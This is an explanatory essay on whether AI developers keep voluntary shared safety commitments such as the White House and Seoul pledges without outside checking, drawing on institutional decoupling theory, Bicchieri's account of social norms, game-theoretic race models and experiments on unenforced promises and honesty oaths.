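# Do AI developers keep shared safety promises when no one outside checks?

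## What does it mean to endorse a safety norm, and what counts as conforming?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public safety promises, many of them joint and most of them voluntary. The earliest joint set dates from July 2023, when OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers agreed on eight commitments with the White House. In the text OpenAI published, the first commits the companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised to pay particular attention to biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the use of outside tools, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as discrimination.

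A company that signs this promise may also write a policy that sets out who tests a new model, when, and for what. Its staff may follow that policy, giving testers the model before release and acting on what they find. The testing may then make the model less dangerous than it would otherwise be. Each of these steps can happen without the next. A company can sign but write no policy, write a good policy but skip it in the week before a launch, or run every test on a list that leaves out the one danger that matters. Outsiders can see the signature and usually the policy, but they have much more trouble seeing whether staff followed the policy and whether the testing made the model safer.

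An organisation endorses a norm when it publicly states that it accepts the norm, for example by signing a commitment or publishing a policy. It conforms when its conduct matches the norm it endorsed, whatever the reason. The effect of endorsement is the difference between what a signatory does and what it would have done without signing.

Conformity to a promise is different from the promise's effect, though the two are easily confused. The signatories of the red-teaming promise declared in the same text that robust red-teaming is "essential for building successful products". A company that believes this has a commercial reason to test its models and would have done so anyway, so it conforms even though signing didn't change its behavior. Suppose ten companies sign and nine of them test. If eight of the nine would have tested anyway, conformity is 90%, but the promise changed the behavior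 of only one company. A promise can also change a company's behavior substantially even if the company breaks it. For example, a company that used to give outside testers two days might promise them a month and then give them two weeks.

Nobody can observe the same company both signing and not signing, so researchers have to estimate the effect of signing from comparisons. The obvious comparison, between signatories and everyone else, is a poor one because companies choose what they sign. Meta joined the White House commitments but declined the European Union's code of practice two years later, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. If companies mostly commit to what they already do, signatories will look better than non-signatories even if signing has no effect.

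To judge whether a company has conformed to a norm, someone has to decide what the norm requires. Some of the White House commitments are fairly specific. For example, the companies promised a public report for every significant new model within scope, which readers can check for. Others are so vague that it is hard to imagine a company breaking them, such as the promises to "work toward information sharing" and to prioritise research on societal risks. The scope clause matters even more, because the promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If this means the frontier as of July 2023, the promises cover nearly every major model since. If the frontier moves with the industry, they don't cover a new model that is second to a rival's, and a developer could release that model untested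 without breaking its promise.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most of the evidence about what AI developers do comes from two kinds of document that they write themselves.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a framework. Twelve developers had published frameworks by the time METR compared their contents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

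In a typical framework, the developer names a danger, such as a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the danger would become serious, and tests its models against it. A model that reaches the threshold must get stronger safeguards. Some protect the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), and others limit what users can get the model to do. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI promises not to release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

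Many frameworks contain a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if safeguards cannot hold its risks below a stated level. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. The Seoul signatories made the same promise jointly. AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits them, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But the developer sets the threshold and judges whether the remaining risk falls below it.

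The developer can also rewrite the framework. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain themselves publicly. That's reasonable in a young field, but it means that a company that has departed from its own policy can conform again by changing either what it does or the policy. Anyone who reports that a developer "complied with its framework" therefore needs to add which version, and whether that version still does what the company promised in Seoul. Frameworks are no longer purely voluntary in California, where Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

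A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report on testing and risks that a developer publishes with a model. It corresponds to the public report that developers promised in the White House commitments, which was to cover the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. A company states what it will do in its framework, before the model comes out, and then reports what it did in the card.

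A company's conduct (what it does) can differ from its disclosure (what it says it does). When a company promises to publish a report, publishing is the conduct, so anyone can spot a breach if the card is missing. When it promises to red-team, the card is only the company's own account of its testing. A thorough card may describe a thin effort written up well, and a company may leave excellent work out of its card because it considers the details too sensitive to publish. Both the White House and Seoul texts leave room for such omissions.

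### Decoupling

Sociologists studied the gap between organisations' rules and their work long before AI companies existed. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations have so many offices, programmes and written procedures when earlier research had found that daily work often doesn't follow them. They argued that organisations adopt these structures because society expects them of a respectable organisation, and that adopting them brings legitimacy and support whether or not they work. But general rules fit particular cases badly, and following them to the letter takes time and money. An organisation that rejects the rules loses support, and so does one that admits its rules don't describe its work. The stable solution is to keep the formal structure and let daily work differ from it. This lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice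 is called decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be worst where outsiders cannot easily judge the product, as in schools, government bureaucracies, and research and development units. AI safety seems similarly hard to judge. If a developer releases a model and no disaster follows, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

They also expected organisations in one industry to look alike on paper and differ in practice, which is a reason to take little comfort from twelve similar safety frameworks. They expected decoupled organisations to avoid inspection, since it would document the gap between policy and practice. More surprisingly, they thought outsiders would help them avoid it. Accrediting agencies, trustees and governments often accept credentials at face value because that is easier than checking them.

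All this is theory, and Meyer and Rowan offered examples and propositions to test but no data of their own. Westphal and Zajac studied an actual case in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, large American corporations faced pressure to show that their managers were under control, and many adopted programmes to buy back their own shares. Over the six years of the study, some companies carried out the programmes and others left them largely symbolic. Buybacks are convenient to study because researchers can compare the money spent with what was announced, whereas red-teaming leaves no comparable public record.

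A gap between policy and practice, known as decoupling, doesn't prove that anyone lied. Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organisations mostly act in good faith and work hard to get good results. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled for different reasons. Where a company had no firm-wide coordination, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged from many local responses. If an AI developer's policy team writes a framework that its engineers never read, the gap may be unintentional, but the result for the public is much the same as if it were planned.

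In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of the research, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that the focus on policies nobody practises had drawn attention away from a more common and more consequential gap, between means and ends. An organisation with this gap does what its policy prescribes, but the practice doesn't serve its goal. Suppose a developer's framework requires a test for biological weapons risk before every release. The staff run the test each time, but they prompt the model carelessly, so it performs below its real ability and the model card records a result under the threshold that doesn't reflect the real risk. Developers know about this problem. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing, though the other five do not.

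Bromley and Powell expected organisations with this second problem to grow more complex internally, keep reforming themselves, and divert resources from their core goals into monitoring. A developer could therefore publish longer cards and revise its framework every few months without making its models safer. Stricter checking might even make things worse if it pushed companies to favour tests that are easy to audit over more informative ones.

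### Forms of checking

Checks on a promise differ in how much the checker can see beyond what the company chooses to show, and in how easily the company can remove the checker. The list below runs roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. No check. The company signs and nobody asks again.
2. Self-report. The company describes its own conduct, in a system card for example. If the description flatters, only an insider is in a position to object.
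3. Scrutiny of published documents. Academics, journalists or campaigners compare frameworks and cards with the promises, and sometimes give scores. They can catch a missing card or a contradiction. They can't catch a failed test that the company left out.
4. Peer review. Another developer examines the work. A rival has the expertise, and the company may let it see things the public can't. It also knows that its own turn will come, which is a reason to go easy.
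5. Paid audit. An outside firm examines private records and systems under contract. It can see a great deal, but the company under audit normally picks it and pays it.
6. Inspection with legal powers. A public authority can demand evidence and punish a refusal, and the company cannot dismiss it.

External monitoring is checking by a body that the developer does not control and that can see more than the developer publishes. Self-reports don't qualify because the developer does the checking, and neither does scrutiny of published documents, because it covers only what the developer chose to release. Whether peer reviews and paid audits qualify depends on the contract. The order of these forms of checking is only rough, because an inspector with wide powers but too few staff may well find less than a good auditor.

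In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case against relying on published documents. They argue that public information rarely shows under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some of that secrecy is legitimate, so demanding more transparency won't fix the problem, and they want auditors to have deep access to non-public information instead. Several of the co-authors have an interest in the answer because they work at organisations that evaluate AI models, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

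Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that an audit can mean little. Developers can currently heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. Of the four levels of assurance the paper defines, current practice reaches only the lowest, at which the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. They also want auditors to choose their own measures, and not merely confirm that a company ran the tests it picked. Confirmation can show that a company isn't following its policy, but an auditor has to question the tests to detect a practice that is followed and doesn't work.

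### The shared texts

Four texts contain most of the promises that competing developers share. Two of them gained signatories later. Eight companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined the White House commitments in September 2023, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*, and METR counts four additions to the Seoul list.

| Text | Signatories | Main promises | Who checks |
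|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers; eight more companies in September | Red-team major new models; protect unreleased weights; publish a report with each significant model | Nobody named |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Set risk thresholds; publish a safety framework; do not develop or release a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | Nobody named; companies explain what part outsiders play, "if at all" |
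| EU Code of Practice (2025) | 21 companies by September 2026; xAI for the safety chapter only | Document models; follow a copyright policy; manage the gravest risks of the most advanced models | The European Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act |
| White House Accord (2026) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls; an internal team to verify them; an outside audit; a board committee | An auditor that each company engages |

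Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is the only one of the three texts not backed by law that commits every signatory to an outside audit. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies could therefore pass quite different audits.

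The EU Code is voluntary in a different sense. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act's legal duties apply either way, both to Google, which signed, and to Meta, which declined. Signing gives a company a way to show that it complies with those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories also get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi reported that they could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that don't sign must prove their compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

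## Why would a developer keep a promise that nobody checks?

Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments name anyone to check them. A developer could sign, skip the work, release its model weeks earlier and face no official penalty. Suppose two rival developers have both promised to put every new model through a long test before release. Each wants the other to test properly but loses time by doing so itself. Whether either has a reason to keep its promise depends largely on what it believes the other is doing and what would happen if the other caught it cheating.

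### Beliefs about other people

In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) explains social norms by the beliefs of the people who follow them. On her account, people who follow a norm know that the rule exists and applies to their situation. They believe that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation has to include the possibility of punishment or reward. Their preference to conform is conditional on these beliefs, so if they stop believing that others conform, they no longer want to either.

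This condition separates a norm from a shared habit. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but that expectation isn't why they wear them. Similarly, a developer that tests its models because tested models sell better would keep testing if its rivals stopped. Other developers care a great deal about what rivals do, and some have a written competitor clause that lets them relax a safeguard, or not pause, depending on their rivals' conduct.

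A joint signature can change some of these beliefs more than others. It makes the rule known, at least where the text is clear. It also strengthens normative expectations considerably, because a company that signs alongside fifteen others, in front of two governments, must realize that others expect something of it.

Signing does much less to create the empirical expectation, the belief that others will conform. In Bicchieri's account, people form that belief by watching others conform over a long time or by seeing the results, and a new promise has no such record. Rivals have reason to treat a signature as evidence only if a company that meant to cheat would have been less likely to sign, and such a company has almost no reason not to sign a promise that nobody checks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when other actors believe that whoever made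 it will follow through, so even a sincere signature may not be credible.

Signing may help more when people start out too pessimistic about each other. Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. If developers are likewise willing to test but convinced that the others won't, public signatures give them new information about each other.

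Testing also happens in private, and Bicchieri points out that people may endorse a norm in public but break it in private when they can hide the breach. She lists fear of punishment and the wish to please among the reasons for conforming, and both depend on someone noticing. People can also conform because they think what others expect of them is reasonable, even when nobody is watching. A safety team may well feel that way, but the executive who sets the launch date may not. Bicchieri's account concerns people, so it doesn't settle whose beliefs count inside a company.

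### When a signature is enough

How much belief a developer needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose. The table shows two versions of the testing promise with invented payoffs, where higher numbers are better for the developer.

| What the two developers do | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 4 each | 3 each |
| One violates, the other complies | Violator 3, complier 0 | Violator 4, complier 0 |
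| Both violate | 2 each | 1 each |

In the assurance game, also called the stag hunt, each developer does best when both test, perhaps because an accident at either company would hurt the whole industry. A developer that cheats while the other tests scores 3, because it gets to market first but with an untested model.

If the rival complies with probability p, complying gives the developer 4p on average, since it gets 4 when the rival complies and nothing when it doesn't. Violating gives the developer 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Complying is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least 2/3.

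A developer that sees a 50% chance of its rival testing will cheat, even though it would prefer that both test. If a joint signature raises its estimate to 75%, it will comply without anyone checking, and so will a rival that reasons the same way. But if the signature raises the estimate from 30% to only 60%, the developer will still cheat. Only experiments can show how much a promise alone changes these estimates.

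Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, make the same comparison for any payoffs in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They found that cooperation is more likely when a company trusts the other side more to cooperate, gains more if both do, loses less by cooperating alone, gains less by cheating, and does worse if everyone cheats. A signature mainly affects trust, while customers, courts and regulators change the payoffs. Askell and colleagues think these outside pressures are the most likely reason drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety.

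### When cheating pays

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by breaking the promise, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival keeps the promise, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival breaks it. Even a developer that completely trusts its rival therefore has a reason to break the promise. Both developers do so and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each by keeping it.

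*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and capability races as a prisoner's dilemma. Safety promises probably divide in a similar way, because running a promised test delays a developer by some weeks, while a developer that keeps a pledge to pause could lose the lead.

Bicchieri thinks a norm of cooperation can get people out of the prisoner's dilemma because those who follow it, and expect others to follow it, come to prefer mutual cooperation to cheating. For them, the dilemma becomes a coordination game much like the assurance game. Other players still see it as a prisoner's dilemma, and a norm follower who watches others defect may go back to playing it as one. Each player therefore has to guess which kind of opponent they face.

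A developer that cares only about its payoffs can still have a reason to comply if the game repeats. Developers release one model after another, so each release can be treated as a round. Suppose both developers comply until one catches the other cheating, after which neither ever complies again. T is the payoff from violating alone, R is the payoff when both comply, and P is the payoff when both violate. A payoff one round later is worth only d times as much as the same payoff now, because the developer is impatient or the contest may end. The probability that the rival detects a violation in the round when it happens is q.

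If both always comply, each gets R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A developer that cheats once gets T in that round. With probability q the rival finds out, and the future is worth dP/(1 − d). Otherwise the future is worth dR/(1 − d), as before. Cheating therefore gains T − R now and costs qd(R − P)/(1 − d) later, on average. Compliance holds when the cost is at least as large as the gain, which means:

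q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

A developer that plans to cheat in every round faces the same condition. With the payoffs in the table and d = 0.9, q has to be at least 0.1 × 1 / (0.9 × 2), or about 0.06. At that rate, a developer that cheated on every release could expect to go uncaught by its rival until about the eighteenth. It would still only break even, because a hostile future is so much worse than a cooperative one.

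If skipping one test let a developer capture a market for years, T might rise to 13, and the required q would rise to about 0.56. The two developers would then earn more by taking turns to cheat than by both complying, so the promise itself starts to look unprofitable for them. Nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers, so the numbers only illustrate that the detection rate a promise needs grows in proportion to the extra profit from breaking it.

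How much a developer values the future also matters. With T at 13, if d falls below about 0.83, even certain detection isn't enough to deter cheating. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress could make responsible development more like a game that companies play once, with no later rounds in which to punish a cheat.

A broken promise can be discovered without an inspector. An engineer may change jobs and talk, an employee may leak a test schedule to a journalist, or the rival may try the released model and find a fault that a long test would have caught. A 6% chance per release that something like this happens seems plausible, but 56% seems high. The chance also depends on the violation, since many people inside a company know whether a test took place, but far fewer know whether it was any good.

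In this game, a developer punishes its rival for skipping safety tests by skipping its own, so part of the harm falls on the public.

A signed promise still matters when developers face the same choice repeatedly. If each developer expects the other to cheat in every round, neither gains by being the only one to test, so permanent cheating is also stable. A joint promise can help them settle on testing instead and agree on what counts as cheating, while the chance of detection gives them a reason to keep testing.

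### False alarms

So far we have assumed that the rival never accuses an honest developer. In practice, it might misread a leaked memo, or see a fault in a model and wrongly conclude that the developer skipped a test. Let f be the probability that cooperation breaks down in a round when both comply. False accusations weaken the incentive to comply, because complying no longer guarantees future cooperation and violating adds only q − f to the risk of a breakdown.

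A cooperative future was worth (R − P)/(1 − d) more than a hostile one. With false alarms the difference shrinks to (R − P)/(1 − d + df), and the condition becomes:

q − f ≥ (1 − d + df)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

With the table's payoffs, d = 0.9 and a false alarm in one round out of twenty, q has to be at least about 0.13, roughly double what it was without false alarms. The false alarms also reduce the arrangement's value to each developer from 30 to about 24, even if neither ever cheats. With T at 13 and the same rate of false alarms, q has to be at least about 0.86.

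A milder punishment would limit the damage. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can stop errors and misreadings from setting off a cycle of distrust. But forgiveness also weakens the deterrent against cheating. If the developers go back to complying after five rounds of mutual violation, the required q rises from about 0.06 to about 0.14, even without false alarms.

### Models of the race

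Both games assume that developers are tempted to cheat. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) derives that temptation from the race itself. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

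If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), or total safety when µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 1/2 for two teams and 4/5 for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance to zero.

Knowing more about capability can make disaster more likely. For the same two teams at full enmity, the formulas give a 2/3 chance of disaster if each team knows its own capability, and also if each knows both. A team takes more risks with safety when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. This is a reason for caution about revealing how far ahead each developer is. It has little bearing on whether someone should check the tests, because the teams learn about capability and not about whether anyone is cutting corners. They also choose a safety level only once, so no team can respond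 if another cheats.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) added promises to a model of a race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In each round, a team works either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and 1.5 times as fast in their main examples. The first team to finish wins a large prize, but a team that worked unsafely may lose everything in a disaster. At that speed, their formulas imply that teams are better off if everyone works unsafely when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, teams choose to work safely on their own. Between those levels, they would be better off if everyone worked safely, but they drift towards unsafe work.

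In this model, two teams can promise each other to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. If one team breaks the promise, its partner or an outside institution can slow that team down. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 teams that tend to copy whichever strategies are doing well. In the lower part of the problem range, teams that promised, complied and punished cheats came to dominate. At low risk, teams that openly refused to promise took over, which Han and colleagues count as a good outcome because fast work is then worth the danger. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some teams that promised and cheated survived.

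In Han and colleagues' model, only the decision to join is voluntary. The partner sees every violation, so q is 1, and the sanction works. The White House and Seoul commitments provide for neither detection nor sanctions. Han and colleagues make a good case for voluntary commitments with reliable detection and effective sanctions that put little burden on whoever imposes them, but such commitments are very different from a signature alone.

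Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied violations that stay hidden for a while. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves to stay level with safety knowledge. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

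In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. A single disaster rate summarises the danger of racing. If that rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last, because either firm gains by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and constant racing isn't. Between these values both are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

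In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them. Under their formulas, for firms that start level, joint pacing is worth 0.40 and joint racing about 0.34. Yet a leader that slows down alone against a rival that always races gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races. The difference is tiny, but it is enough to keep a profit-seeking firm racing. The range between the cutoffs has the structure of an assurance game, so a joint promise has the best chance of helping there.

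Developers also run new models internally before release, so rivals learn of their progress late. A firm that secretly speeds up can use this delay to build a lead that its rival cannot undo. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the disaster rate is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. At lower rates, pacing cannot last even with full openness, and at higher rates, it can last however long the delay. They suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff, could shorten the delay. Knowing a rival's capability made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it makes restraint easier here because these firms can react to what they learn.

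The weak point of Fudenberg and Koh's model is its assumption that both firms know the disaster rate and agree on it. A developer that thinks the danger is small will behave as if the rate were in the lowest range and race, regardless of what its rival has signed. Askell and colleagues raised this concern earlier, since a cautious company has less reason to comply if it expects a less cautious rival to cheat. But the firms in the model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

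Models of rival states tend to be bleaker. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each economy values its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and competition drives safety to the bare minimum. The formula has no term for the harm from a disaster, so the assumptions account for much of the pessimism. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more hopeful about agreements with verification. It argues that the stability of such agreements depends on how much the first defector improves its chance of winning, and that verification can make a large lead harder to build.

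Verification may still fail near the end of a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it can stabilise a race towards artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-level abilities) while no developer is close. But a developer that is behind may rush to deploy an unsafe system if it learns that its rival is about to deploy first. The paper therefore proposes pairing verification with an agreement to share the prize. In the repeated game above, a rival's imminent deployment is like a last round, when a developer could gain enormously by cheating and has little future cooperation to lose.

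### Objections to the race picture

Being first may be worth less than these models assume. Askell and colleagues point out that a company entering a market later can use the leader's research, learn from its customers and face clearer regulation, and they cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. If that is true of AI, a developer gains little by skipping a test. They describe their own analysis as covering one of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which moving first brings at least a moderate advantage.

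Askell and colleagues think AI development could also be a perpetual contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. A company in such a contest still has reason to hurry when its rivals are close. But there is always another release, so a rival has time to find out about a violation and respond.

Another objection is that the line between complying and cheating is not always clear. As Askell and colleagues admit, companies can invest more or less in safety, and may invest too little without realising it. Suppose a developer tests for four weeks, but its rival thought both had promised eight. The developer may honestly believe that it complied. If the rival retaliates, it may end the arrangement over a misunderstanding. If it does nothing, a developer that cheats deliberately can use the same excuse. Vague promises therefore make violations harder to detect and false alarms more common.

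Talk of a race can also help to create one. Askell and colleagues warn that needlessly adversarial rhetoric about AI development, and treating companies as driven only by profit, may become self-fulfilling. In the assurance game, a developer complies if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to comply. If it keeps hearing that its rival will do anything to win, its estimate may fall below two-thirds before either company has broken a promise.

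## Do people keep unenforced promises in experiments?

Standard game theory predicts that talk changes nothing when people gain by breaking an agreement and nobody enforces it. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested that prediction with volunteers who shared a resource resembling a fishing ground. In each round, participants divided their tokens between the shared resource and a safe alternative that paid five cents a token. The shared resource paid more if the group used it lightly, but heavy use cut everyone's returns. Each participant therefore gained by putting more tokens into it while the others held back.

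Some groups could talk, some could fine one another, and some could do both, but no outside authority enforced anything. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1998) reports the results, along with those of related experiments. When participants couldn't talk, those with 10 tokens each earned an average of 37% of the maximum. Those with 25 tokens each could do more damage, and they earned slightly less than nothing.

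After ten rounds, the researchers let some groups meet face to face before each later round. Participants agreed on how much each would invest, then went back to their terminals and decided in private. The 10-token groups now earned close to 100% of the maximum and broke their agreements on 19 of 368 occasions (5%). The 25-token groups, for whom cheating was more tempting, broke theirs 13% of the time.

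| What 25-token groups could do | Share of maximum earned | Defection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | No agreement to break |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fine one another, no talk | 39% before costs | No agreement to break |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85%, or 69% after costs | Not given |
| Choose their own rules and fines: four groups that did | 93% | 4% |
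| Choose their own rules and fines: two groups that didn't | 56% | 42% |

Fines did little good without talk. Participants paid between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from someone else, and the cost of the fines wiped out the group's gains from better behavior. Some participants who had been heavy users fined people they suspected of having fined them. Groups that talked once and then used fines did better, but after costs they earned only seven points more than groups that talked before every round and had no fines.

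*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2016) later tested non-binding agreements and peer punishment in a related game. Agreements worked significantly better than punishment, which did not raise cooperation with or without an agreement. The evidence that promises can work without punishment therefore looks stronger than the evidence that peer punishment adds much.

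The four groups that wrote their own rules have the most impressive results in the table, but they chose to write them, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Six groups are too few to tell.

A more important caveat is that the groups that talked learned their total investment after every round, so they knew at once if someone had cheated, though not who. They scolded the unknown culprit, with remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and this was often enough to make the cheat comply again. AI developers test in private and see no such total. The experiment therefore shows that people often keep promises without formal penalties when they can reliably detect a breach, which is a more favourable situation than the White House or Seoul commitments create.

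Scolding can't be the whole explanation, though. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, reviewed experiments in which people played only once, so nobody could complain in a later round. Cooperation still rose dramatically when they could talk first. This may be because talking makes people feel part of a group, or because it prompts them to follow a social norm. Bicchieri favours the second explanation, which fits her account of norms.

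### What others do and what they approve of

A joint signature shows developers more about what others expect of them than about what others will do. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) studied which of these beliefs affects behavior more when the two conflict.

Researchers used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. They shifted the deciders' expectations towards fairness or selfishness. When deciders believed that others did one thing but approved of another, their beliefs about what others did predicted their choices. Beliefs about approval had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for beliefs about conduct. A developer that reacted like these participants would give little weight to a rival's signature on a safety promise if it thought the rival was cutting its tests short.

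*Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when people watch violations over time, using a game with 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each student and a charity of the student's choice started every round with $10. The student could give money to the charity, take money from it, or do neither. A separate survey confirmed that students considered it inappropriate to take money, yet between 42% and 45% of participants did so in the first round.

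The students then made the same choice 19 more times, in groups of two or four. Among those who could not see one another's choices, the average transfer to the charity fell by a statistically insignificant 49 cents from its first-round level. Among those who could see them, it fell by $2.19. For every dollar that others in the group took on average, a student's own transfer fell by about 24 cents in the next round, but seeing others give had no detectable effect.

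In a third version, students also learned whether the others had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. Students now responded to generosity as well as to taking, and the average transfer fell by only 75 cents. A sense of similarity to the others may explain the difference, but Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a further version with random answers to be sure.

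Taking spread in this game even though the students weren't competing and one student's taking cost the others nothing. Another of the team's experiments, with 174 students, suggests that this is partly because people who see others take money come to think that taking is less wrong.

This complicates the idea that the risk of exposure keeps developers to their promises. If the public learns that a developer skipped a promised test and the developer faces no consequences, other developers may conclude that skipping tests is normal. They will also probably hear more about breaches than about tests that rivals ran properly, because routine tests are rarely news. A shared professional identity might counteract this if safety staff at competing developers see each other as colleagues, but the people who decide on launches may not feel the same way.

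### Oaths and codes of ethics

The largest experiment on unenforced promises concerns individual honesty. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested 21 oaths on about 21,500 people in Britain and the United States. According to IESE, the business school of one of the researchers, participants earned income by sorting numbers and paid tax only on the income they reported, so they could make more money by lying.

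Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* reports that people declared 82.3% of their income on average without an oath and 86.2% with one. The oaths raised the average by just 3.9 percentage points, closing a little over a fifth of the gap to full reporting. They could make only a minority more honest, because 31.3% of people without an oath cheated at all.

The effect varied widely between oaths. Ten of the 21 significantly increased honesty, by 4.5 to 8.5 points, and the best cut unreported income nearly in half. The other eleven had no statistically significant effect. According to the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*, specific wording worked best. The White House commitments are vaguer, which seems to make them less likely to be kept. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which oaths would work best, so drafting a good promise is also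 hard.

Smaller studies give reasons for caution. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of experiments in which a common form of oath reduced cheating only slightly (by 0.13 standard deviations), considerably less than earlier reviews had found. In one experiment, people cheated more after taking the oath. Most earlier studies outside the laboratory had found no evidence that oaths work.

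*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* tested people the researchers describe as future managers, a group closer to the people who run companies. Participants sent messages to another player and could profit by lying. Signing an oath to tell the truth reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. The evidence for this overall drop is weak (p = 0.07 on a one-sided test), but lies that hurt the other player fell by more than half. The oath had much less effect on lies that benefited both players.

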